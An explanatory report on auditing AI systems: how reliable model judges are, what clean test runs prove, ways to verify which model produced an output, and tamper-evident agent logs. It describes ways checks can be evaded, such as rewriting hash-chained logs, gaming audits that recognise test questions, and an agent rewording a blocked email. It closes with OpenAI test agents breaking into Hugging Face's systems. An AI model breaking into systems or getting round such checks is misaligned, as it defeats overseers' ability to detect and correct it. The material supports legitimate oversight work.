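All of these scores also depend on a model's judgement of the transcript. Researchers have compared model judges with people on several tests of this kind. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which covers undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88.9%).

A judge that agrees with people 87% of the time can still be consistently too strict or too lenient. *The Culture Within* (2026) used two judges to decide whether answers fitted documented cultural norms, and both agreed with people about as often as the judge in *EUDAIMONIA* did. But when a judge and a person disagreed, the judge was stricter in about 86% of cases. People passed 59% of the answers and the judges passed about 49%. An auditor who reported the judges' pass rate would have given a figure about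 10 points too low, and running more tests would not have corrected it.

Judges do worse when they have to identify what went wrong. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), the judge's scores correlated closely with those of 50 human raters (*r* = 0.84), but the two agreed on whether a response was a pass, a fail or borderline only 70% of the time. Their agreement on which specific failures had occurred was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the correlation for a quality such as helpfulness was only 0.42. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models will go along with research misconduct, found that people and judges agreed least on the covert prompts. People also agreed least with one another on those prompts, so the disagreement is partly due to the cases being hard.

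None of these studies tested the judges in Petri or SimpleAudit, for which there is less evidence. Gautam and colleagues compared SimpleAudit's judges with a stronger model and leave comparison with people to future work. The smallest judge gave a low-severity or passing grade to 44% of the cases that the stronger model rated serious, and two larger judges did so for about 10%. For Petri, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used 65 hand-labelled transcripts to check one measure, whether the target's output mentions that it may be in a test. The paper states that its other scores rest on judgments nobody has validated.

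The limited evidence on Petri's judges concerns their consistency. When Anthropic had a judge score each transcript twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 seemed to score OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did. Using several judges from different companies helps with such bias. Slater and colleagues used three, none of them related to the targets, and found moderate agreement among them (0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

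Sometimes a judge refuses to score a transcript. Slater and colleagues first used Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge but dropped it because it refused so often. Meridian Labs has since changed Petri so that a refusal leaves the score blank instead of stopping the program. But the transcripts a judge refuses to score probably include some of the worst, so an average that leaves them out may look too good.

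A judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the judge catches 90 of those failures but also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 good runs. It will report 288 failures, 198 of them false alarms, so the apparent failure rate will be nearly three times the true one. Someone can read the 288 transcripts and throw out the false alarms, but they would have to read the other 9,712 to find the 10 missed failures.

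### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose now that the judge is perfect and an auditor runs a system 300 times without a single failure. It is tempting to conclude that the system doesn't fail. But if the true failure rate is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that comes to about 5%. The usual convention is to rule out only those rates that would have produced the clean result less than 5% of the time, so the auditor solves

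(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

and gets *p* ≈ 0.0099. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be anything up to about 1%. If the deployed system takes a million actions, that allows for up to 10,000 failures. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
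| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But to show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 actions, an auditor needs about 300,000 runs without a failure, which is expensive.

The runs also have to be independent. Ten reruns of 30 scenarios make 300 runs, but if a model tends to handle a scenario the same way each time, the reruns add little information. If all ten reruns of each scenario always agree, the auditor has only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. An auditor usually learns more from new scenarios than from extra reruns of old ones.

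If the judge misses 44% of failures, as SimpleAudit's smallest judge did when compared with the stronger model's verdicts, 300 runs with nothing flagged are compatible with a failure rate of about 1.8%.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test cases resemble the cases that occur in use. In *Petri 2.0* each model went through 362 conversations. If a model had never deceived the user, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.8% on its rate of deception, but only for conversations that Petri's auditors produce from Petri's scenarios. The formula can't correct for the difference between those conversations and ordinary use. The rate in ordinary use might be much lower, because many of the scenarios are traps, or it might be higher for some kind of request that the scenarios don't include.

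Outside tests are strongest when they find a failure, because that result is much easier to interpret than finding none. One confirmed case is enough to show that the system can fail in that way, however the auditor came across it.

### Causes and untested settings

Even a well-measured effect may leave the cause unknown. Gauthier and colleagues showed that switching on X's algorithm changed what people saw and what they thought. Their data can't show whether someone at X wrote a rule favouring conservative posts or whether the algorithm simply promotes whatever gets the most reactions. Posts in the algorithmic feed had far more likes than those in the chronological feed, which fits the second explanation without ruling out the first. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, and finding that out requires looking inside the system.

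As with HMRC's pilot, a test's result holds only for the settings in which it ran. A standard Petri audit examines a model with instructions and tools that the auditor has invented, so it would have missed the changes behind the Claude Code complaints. Meridian Labs' add-on, *Petri Dish*, is more realistic. It runs the target inside one of three real coding assistants, with that assistant's own system prompt and tools, although the auditor still makes up most of the tools' results. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared audits with and without it on 24 coding scenarios. Inside the real assistant, the average "concerning" score for Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell slightly. The surrounding software can therefore raise or lower the score, and an auditor who has tested the model only without that software can't tell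 which.

An operator may use different settings for different countries or customers, and can change them after a test. It could also treat an auditor's account differently from other accounts, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Someone who tests a model through a company's programming interface usually relies on the company to say truthfully which model is answering.

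## Proving which model or program produced an output

A language model's reply carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it. Many customers buy access through a relay, an intermediary that passes their requests to a model and returns the answers. A relay can save money by advertising an expensive model and using a cheap one. *KBF* (2026), which presents a test for this substitution, cites measurement studies that found such deceptive claims among unofficial resellers.

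Testers and regulators, as well as customers, need to know which model a company is running. When an institute tests a model before its release, or a regulator approves one, the public benefits only if the company then serves that same model. An honest company also needs to know if it suspects an intruder has altered its servers. Asking the operator isn't enough, because the operator may have substituted the model or may not know that someone else did. If outsiders could check the computation itself, they would not have to rely on the operator's answer.

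There are four main ways to prove which model or program produced an output. From roughly weakest to strongest, they are statistical tests of the replies, rerunning the computation, signed statements from trusted hardware, and cryptographic proofs.

### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

An API (application programming interface) lets other programs send requests to a model. An auditor with only API access can still look for patterns in the model's answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) does this by asking for random numbers, because language models are bad at choosing them and favour some over others.

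Suppose the advertised model answers "42" to 30% of such requests, and a cheaper model does so 10% of the time. If a relay uses the cheaper model for everything, an auditor needs about 30 requests for an 80% chance of noticing, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest relay. If the relay diverts one request in ten, the share of 42s drops from 30% to 28%, and the auditor needs about 3,200 requests for the same chances. The difference is ten times smaller, so detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as much data. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls these two kinds of cheating full substitution and mixed routing.

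Published tests need less data than this because they use more of the information in each reply. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. The requests cost cents, and scoring the replies took a few minutes on the auditor's own graphics processor (GPU). *KBF* uses questions at the edge of what a model knows and compares the suspect relay's answers with those from the developer's official API. In a trial covering 16 endpoints (separately addressed model services) from eight model families, it caught all 155 of the "economically relevant" substitutions.

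Neither test raised a false alarm, but the samples of honest services were small (16 for *KBF* and 26 for Mei and colleagues). By the same reasoning as for 300 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17% for *KBF* and 11% for Mei and colleagues. A newspaper that tested 500 honest relays could therefore falsely accuse dozens of them, so it should repeat any test that a relay fails.

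Mei and colleagues point out that providers can legitimately serve the same model in many ways, for example with different settings for how randomly it picks words. A good test has to tolerate these differences, which gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat.

A provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work on spoofed fingerprints. A burst of requests for random numbers would be easy to spot. *KBF* calls for questions that look harmless and that the auditor can keep replacing, which should make the test harder to detect.

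These tests are cheap enough for anyone to run, and they work well for checking resellers, whose replies can be compared with those from the developer's API. They are less useful for checking the developer of a secret model, because outsiders have no other copy of the model to compare the developer's replies against.

### Rerunning the computation

If the weights are public, an auditor can run the model on the same prompt and check whether it gives the same reply. This approach worked well for Community Notes, but differences in arithmetic can make the same language model give different replies to the same prompt, even if nobody has tampered with either run.

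Computers round most of a model's numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that results change with the low-level software, the order of the additions, and how many requests the chip processes together.

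These differences are usually tiny, but a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the two replies diverge from there. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating. *VeriLLM* (2025), which covers networks of computers with mixed hardware, calls exact verification infeasible for this reason.

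An auditor can instead check whether two runs are close enough. With *TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal values as it generates a reply. The auditor then runs the finished reply through the same model and compares the values, allowing for rounding. This is much faster than generating the reply again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The fingerprint is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 16 kilobytes for a reply of 2,000 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, on several kinds of hardware.

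These results are strong for such a small record, but they come from experiments and don't rule out a cleverer substitution that stays within the tolerance. The larger problem is that the auditor needs the weights. Anyone can rerun an open model to check a company that hosts it, but only people with a copy of the weights can rerun a closed model, and everyone else has to trust them.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

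An attestation relies on a secret key, stored inside the chip, that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read. When the server starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, and the chip signs that fingerprint with its key. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's help, then compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published software. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, modern processors and some AI chips already have the features this requires.

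Attestation can cover a whole program, including the filters and thresholds around a model. If the benefits agency keeps its threshold in the attested software, changing it from 0.80 to 0.70 changes the fingerprint, and the claimant's charity can detect the change. If the program instead reads the threshold from a database after starting, changing the threshold doesn't affect the fingerprint. An auditor therefore has to find out which settings the fingerprint covers. A similar question arises with X's feed code, because X has not published all its live settings.

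The best-known public example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device to process itself. In this design, Apple publishes the software image (a complete copy of the software that runs on a server) for each production release and records the image's fingerprint in a public log that allows additions but not deletions. Before sending a request, the user's device asks for the servers' attestations. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it.

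This last step matters most because the device ensures that a server running unlogged software can't read the request. The log alone would show only which software Apple says it uses. Apple could still write a version that keeps users' data, but it would have to put that version in the log, where researchers could find it.

Anyone with a suitable Mac can run Apple's research environment, which starts a published software image in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) where they can inspect it and send it requests. When Apple opened the environment in October 2024, it released source code for only some of the components. Researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs, which is slow and takes expertise. So checking that a device communicates only with logged software is much easier for the public than finding out everything that software does.

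Apple built the system to protect privacy, and other companies have turned to attestation for similar reasons. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* gives Google's Private AI Compute as another example. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes research on protecting the code and business plans that users send to its models. Users can check from the attestation which program can read their requests, and an auditor can use it to check which program answered them.

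Attestation can be trusted only if the hardware is secure. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel machines, and anyone who has such a key can sign a false statement about what a server is running. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out remote hackers but not the operator, who is the party under suspicion in an audit.

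The researchers attacked Intel and AMD servers, so their result doesn't show that Private Cloud Compute is broken. But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so an outsider who uses Apple's attestations to check on Apple has to trust that Apple hasn't built a way around them. If a different company made the chip, the operator would need that company's help or a physical attack to cheat.

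### How a cryptographic proof works

A zero-knowledge proof has to convince someone who has neither the weights nor a computer large enough to rerun the model. This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it.

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose an operator claims that a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, each with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. An auditor can instead choose a column *r* of 5,000 random numbers and check that

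*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

which takes only 75 million. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. When each entry of *r* is drawn at random from a billion possible values, the chance that a wrong *C* passes is at most one in a billion.

The auditor in this example still needs to see all three matrices. To avoid that, the operator first makes a commitment, which fixes the numbers without disclosing them. It encodes the numbers with enough redundancy that changing one alters a large part of the encoded data. It then condenses the encoded data into a short fingerprint. The auditor asks for a few values at random positions and checks them against the fingerprint. In practice, the operator derives these questions itself by hashing (computing a fingerprint of) everything it has committed to so far, so it can't adjust its numbers to suit the questions.

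Each opened value reveals a little about the weights unless the system masks it. Solberg's Sable, a proof system for open models, doesn't mask these values. He calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the model's weights. This does no harm if the weights are already public, but it would seriously harm a company that wants to keep them secret.

Proofs also need exact arithmetic. A proof establishes a relation between whole numbers, but ordinary inference (running a model to get its output) rounds in ways that depend on the hardware. Designers therefore replace the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has one correct result. This removes the rounding differences that make reruns by honest parties disagree, but the integer version is a slightly different model.

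Until recently, proving which model produced an output took too long to be practical. An early version of *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that an existing system would need about 23 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token reply and another 18 days to check it.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only some of its weights for each token, about 17 billion of 400 billion.

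First, the provider commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Users download the resulting 6.5 MB commitment. The provider has to make a new one after about 16 million requests, because the masking that hides the weights can protect only a limited number of proofs.

The provider then generates a proof for each request. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 18.8 MB. On one H100, a common data-centre GPU, the program processes about 110 tokens per second. Solberg reports that it works in batches of 24 requests, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

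Finally, the user runs a verifier on the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof. If the reply didn't come from the committed model, the check fails. Verification takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so an ordinary computer without a GPU is fast enough.

Anthropic's report, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), compares FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At its average speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds. Anthropic found that proofs still took about 72 times as much GPU time across its runs as answering with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

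### What FlashProve's proofs cover

FlashProve's 1,024-token limit includes the prompt, so most long conversations and documents don't fit. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it hides a model's weights but not its architecture.

A more basic difficulty is that the integer version may not reproduce what an ordinary version of the model wrote. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports a test with 192 replies from an ordinary version. None of them matched the integer model's first choice at every token. Even a small rate of difference per token makes full matches rare. Solberg cites Anthropic's finding that the integer model's first choice differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If they differed independently at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would match in full less than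 once in a thousand times.

So a provider can't simply add these proofs to its existing service. One option is to give every user the integer model's replies, always choosing the most likely token. Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, and FlashProve doesn't check whether that was done properly. The other option is a looser policy that accepts any token to which the integer model assigns a high enough probability. Anthropic found that checking every token of a reply in this way made no measurable difference to speed. But passing the looser check doesn't establish how the text was generated. A cheaper model could write some sentences that are also likely under the expensive model, and an auditor would need to know the policy's exact limits to judge how much of this text could pass.

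Under the default policy, a proof covers only the token that follows the text in the window. Solberg adds that a reply the provider has cut short would pass as complete.

His own system, Sable, covers more of the reply. Its proofs include every token, the stopping rule, and random choices based on a number the user supplies. However, they are much larger and do not keep the weights secret.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
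|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Cost of proving compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

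The overhead figures aren't directly comparable. Solberg's baseline was his own software for running the integer model, while Anthropic's was vLLM running an ordinary version. The top token from Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions, so users of a provable service would get a somewhat different model from the one whose published test scores they may have read.

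*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to have removed several of these limits. The abstract describes proofs for ordinary floating-point inference with random sampling that also keep the operator's prompts secret. If the claims are correct, providers could add proofs without changing how they serve their models. But the paper is a single-author preprint, its 450-second proof is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and part of its argument for secrecy is unfinished.

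### Whether the verifier itself is correct

A proof is convincing only if the program that checks it rejects false proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and keeps the weights secret. These guarantees also cover a slow verifier written in Lean. They don't cover the fast verifier, written in C++, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof.

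Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same protocol. Someone has to compare them by hand, and the release includes a visual guide to the Lean statements for that purpose. In an important case, an auditor could run both verifiers.

A mistake in a proof program can let a false claim through even when the underlying mathematics is sound. In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes how it used bugs in Google's proof code to produce a misleading proof. Google has since patched the code.

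Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might reveal something about the provider's weights, and this version doesn't protect against that.

For now, nobody can use FlashProve to check a commercial chatbot. Its code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* (UA.News), citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

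### Checking a random sample

An operator can prove only a sample of its replies. If it proves 1 in 100, and each proof takes 72 times as much computing as answering the request, its total computing rises by 72%, or by 94% if each proof takes 94 times as much.

These figures may be too high because Anthropic's comparison used the time vLLM needs to process existing text, and writing a reply token by token usually takes longer. If serving a request takes three times as much GPU time as processing the finished text, proving 1 in 100 requests adds 24%.

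A large service could produce far fewer proofs by sampling requests at random. If an operator substitutes another model in 1% of requests, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one substituted reply, by the formula for 300 clean runs. This holds whether the service answers a hundred thousand requests a day or ten million. At ten million, proving 300 of them adds only about 0.2% to the day's computing, even at 72 times the computing per request. An auditor could check all 300 proofs on a single processor thread in under two hours, after downloading about 5.6 GB.

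| Share of requests substituted | Chance that 300 random checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The calculation holds only if the operator does not know in advance which requests will be checked. Otherwise it can use the real model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. The operator should therefore have to fix its list of requests and replies, for example in a hash-chained log, before it learns which ones it must prove. The selection must come from someone else or from a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw. A missing proof must also count as a failure, because the operator could otherwise report a technical fault whenever a substituted reply is selected.

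Sampling also makes the methods that need less computation more useful. A trusted institute with a copy of the weights could rerun 300 random requests with a method like TOPLOC. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol that replaces full cryptographic proofs with sampling-based checks, because full proofs for models with billions of weights can take hundreds of seconds per query.

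Random sampling can catch a company that cuts costs across its whole service, but it will probably miss an attack on one person. If an operator gives altered replies to one customer in 10,000, and all customers send about the same number of requests, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of including an altered reply. A benefits claimant who wants to verify her own case needs a proof for that case.

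### What a valid proof leaves open

A user also needs to know which model a commitment belongs to. If only the service identifies the model, it can commit to a cheap model and give it the expensive model's name. With an open model, anyone with the technical means can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. For a closed model, an outside evaluator could ask for proofs during its tests and publish the commitment's identifier in its report. Users could then check that their own replies came from the model the evaluator tested, even if neither they nor the evaluator had seen the weights.

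A proof that a particular model produced a reply doesn't make the reply true or safe. The proof will be valid even when the model gives dangerous advice, so people relying on it would still depend on the evaluator's judgement of the model.

Solberg also points out that the user has to receive every token that went into the model, including any system prompt, because a proof about a sequence with hidden text at the start proves a different statement. Most commercial services don't show users the system prompt. If xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts is right, a proof of the model's identity would have passed the whole time, and only someone who could see the instructions would have found the cause.

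In the benefits example, a proof could show that the committed model gave a particular file a score of 0.72. The agency could extend the proof, or an attestation, to cover the comparison with the threshold. But the proof would still be valid if the agency had retrieved the wrong claimant's file, and it wouldn't show whether the payment system carried out the order to suspend. The claimant needs records from the agency and the bank to find that out.

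## Keeping records of actions that outsiders can check

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by choosing one action after another, such as querying a database and then sending an email. Suppose a company's agent reads some customer records and emails one customer another customer's details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to argue that agents need good records as well as good training. Training may make such emails rarer, but when one is sent, the people affected need to know what the agent did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

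The best evidence about the email is a record of the run that sent it, because predictions can't answer those questions. An agent that passes its tests can still fail on rare occasions, and the tests don't show which actions will go wrong. Agents also vary from run to run. Brian Kuan, who wrote a free recorder for agents called halo-record, says (as brian_kuan, in *Show HN*) that an agent given the same prompt 50 times will do 50 slightly different things.

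A record comes too late to prevent the harm, so someone deciding whether to let an agent delete files still needs tests. But the benefits claimant's payment has already stopped, and what happened to her file matters much more to her than how the system behaves on average.

### What a useful record holds

Nian and colleagues list five things that an audit needs from a record. The last column applies them to the benefits agency.

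| Dimension | Question | What the agency's log would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The file the pipeline read, the score, and the call that stopped the payment |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The threshold in force, to compare with the score |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused it? | The chain from the person or program that started the task to the one that acted |
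| Evidence integrity | Can an outsider trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

Each entry should give the time, the data the pipeline read, every model call and tool call with its inputs and results, and any refusals or approvals. A list of only completed actions would not show, for example, that a check had blocked an agent's first email and that the agent had reworded it and tried again. Entries should also identify the versions of the model, program, system prompt and settings. With the prompt version in each entry, an auditor could have checked for themselves whether Grok's antisemitic posts began when its instructions changed.

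One missing field can make a long log useless for a particular question. If the agency's rules require a caseworker to approve every suspension but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from it whether the agency followed the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record. Their framework covers only rules that a program can check. It doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because applying that rule takes judgement.

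Recording need not slow an agent much. Aegis, a tool from the same group, checks each tool call against the operator's rules before the call runs, then writes a signed log entry. In a test, these steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. However, Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a million harmless calls would produce about 12,000 false alarms.

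### A hash chain with four entries

An operator can change an ordinary log. Nian and colleagues found protection against tampering in only two of the approaches they surveyed. halo-record provides this protection with a hash chain. For each new entry, the program puts the content into a standard form, adds the previous entry's fingerprint, and computes a fingerprint of the whole with SHA-256, a public formula. Anyone can repeat the calculation without a secret key. The first entry uses 64 zeros in place of a previous fingerprint. Real fingerprints have 64 characters, but the log below uses invented ones with four.

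| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the entry before | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pipeline read the claimant's file | 0000 | a91c |
| 2 | The model scored the file 0.72 | a91c | 5e07 |
| 3 | A caseworker advised against suspension | 5e07 | c3b8 |
| 4 | The pipeline called the suspension tool | c3b8 | 18f2 |

The agency's published threshold is 0.80, so someone changes the score in entry 2 to 0.82 to make the suspension look proper. Recomputing that entry's fingerprint now gives, say, 77d4, but the stored fingerprint is still 5e07, so the check fails. If the person also replaces the stored fingerprint with 77d4, the check fails at entry 3, which still lists 5e07 as entry 2's fingerprint.

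An editor who controls the whole file can then put 77d4 into entry 3, recompute that entry's fingerprint, copy the result into entry 4 and recompute again. This takes a computer a fraction of a second and leaves the chain consistent. A reader of Kuan's post raised this possibility. It contradicts halo-record's documentation, which says that a chain held by the operator proves that nobody edited it afterwards. Without outside help, a hash chain reveals edits only by people who are careless or can't rewrite the later entries.

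The same goes for deletion. The agency might want to remove entry 3, where the caseworker advised against the suspension. It deletes the entry, makes the old entry 4 point to 5e07, and recomputes that entry's fingerprint as e640. The log now has three entries and passes every check. Removing the newest entry is easier, because no later entry needs repair.

To catch this, a witness outside the operator's control has to regularly store the number of entries and the last fingerprint. If a charity had stored "4 entries, 18f2", anyone could see that the three-entry log ending in e640 was not the log the agency had at the time. After the log has grown, a checker can use the count to find the entry whose fingerprint should be compared with 18f2. The charity learns nothing about the claimant from either value.

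If the witness collects these numbers at midnight, the agency can still rewrite the day's entries before then. Kuan points out that an operator who skips a collection leaves a visible gap. But no witness can detect an action that nobody logged. halo-record's documentation describes the comparison with a witness as a check of completeness. That overstates it, because the comparison covers only entries that existed when the witness last collected the numbers.

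Anyone can run a witness, but outsiders need one they have reason to trust. One commenter on Kuan's post complained that no big name was hosting one. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness himself, and he describes the adopters so far as mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. There is also no agreed format. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft posted with the IETF, the internet standards body, cites at least five related proposals, including Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026), which is meant to help operators meet the EU AI Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems.

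### Actions that never reach the log

halo-record runs inside the agent's own program and records the calls that pass through it. Suppose the agency's agent writes a small script and starts it, and the script emails 500 claimants. The log may have one entry for starting the script and none for the emails. If a caseworker stops a payment by hand in the payment system, the agent's log has no entry at all.

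Where a recorder runs affects which actions it misses. A proxy, a separate program through which the agent sends its requests to the model, is harder for the agent to tamper with. But Kuan notes that a proxy misses much of what companies worry about, because reading a database or writing a file happens in the agent's own code. Neither kind of recorder would show that a vendor had copied a customer's data from the vendor's own servers and used it for something else.

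A record from the receiving end, such as the bank's list of stopped payments, is often better for finding gaps in the agency's log. But it doesn't show why a payment stopped, so the auditor needs both.

### Comparing an agent with its permissions

Even a perfect log of an agent's actions is of little use if nobody has written down what the agent was allowed to do. Praxen, a free tool sponsored by the security company Exabeam, starts from a document called a Worker Remit, which sets out the agent's purpose, the tools and channels it may use, and the actions it must not take. Praxen compares the remit with the agent's code, settings and logs and reports where they differ. If the agency's remit required a caseworker's approval for every suspension, Praxen should flag any code that calls the suspension tool without asking for that approval.

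In one of its standard tests, Praxen examines a sample customer-service agent that OpenAI published. The agent's software kit includes checks on inputs and outputs and a way to require approval for tool calls, but the agent uses none of them. This finding is useful because a reader who saw only the kit's list of features might assume that the protections were active.

Praxen's results vary between runs because it is a set of instructions for a coding agent rather than a fixed set of rules. The model behind that agent has to judge borderline cases, such as whether a flaw is critical or only high in severity. Praxen also gives each agent it assesses a maturity score out of 5. According to its own test notes, the score usually differs by 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs, and the number of findings at each severity level changes by two or three. OpenAI's sample agent has scored from 0.6 to 1.8,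 depending on how much credit the model gave it for protections that the kit switches on by default.

Praxen's results also depend on which files it reads. For a coding agent called Sweep, it found about four critical problems in one set of folders and gave a score of about 1.4. When more folders were included, it found seven or more and the score fell to about 0.9. Anyone comparing two agents, or two versions of one, therefore needs to decide first which files to include.

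In Help Net Security's *Praxen*, Exabeam's Steve Wilson recommends running the analysis several times, reporting the median and range, and combining the material findings from all the runs. The median is sensible for the score. Combining the findings will catch more real problems but also include every run's mistakes, so someone has to check the combined findings. Praxen makes this easier by citing the files behind each finding, and anyone with the code can open those files.

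Praxen samples large logs, so it can miss rare violations. If a log of 10,000 entries contains a single forbidden action, a random sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including it. When the operator has already written a rule in a form that a program can check, an ordinary script that reads every entry is the better tool.

Members of the public also seldom have a remit or logs to check, because operators rarely publish either. A charity could write a remit from an agency's public promises and compare it with published code, but the agency could then dispute the charity's reading of those promises.

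### What flaws in public code show about records

Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit, another of their own tools, to scan the code of six prominent open-source projects and find out whether existing agents are ready for audits. Agent Audit reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

These numbers are only indirect evidence about records, as the researchers acknowledge. The scan checked for security flaws, not whether an auditor could reconstruct a run. A project might keep an excellent log despite having many flaws, or be secure without keeping any log. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite, since an auditor can't trust entries from a system that lets anyone impersonate an agent. Their argument is convincing for some flaws but weaker for unchecked tool inputs, the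 largest group, because a log can accurately record a command that should never have run.

The total also needs some caution, because only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier and one of the six projects, MLAgentBench, is a research benchmark, not a product. A direct test would be to run each agent on known tasks, including some that break a rule, and ask an auditor to work out what happened from the log alone. Nian and colleagues say they have not yet done this for any deployed system.

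### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several organisations then tried to reconstruct what the agents had done, so the incident is a good test of how much people can establish from records.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI agents to read the log and says they did in hours what would normally take days. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one event a minute would need twelve days without a break.

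A fuller timeline followed on July 27. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which gives about 17,600 recovered actions between the early hours of July 9 and the afternoon of July 13. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform's records. This made the reconstruction stronger, because the platform's records could confirm entries in the agents' logs. The true number of actions may be higher, because the company retrieved only some of those logs.

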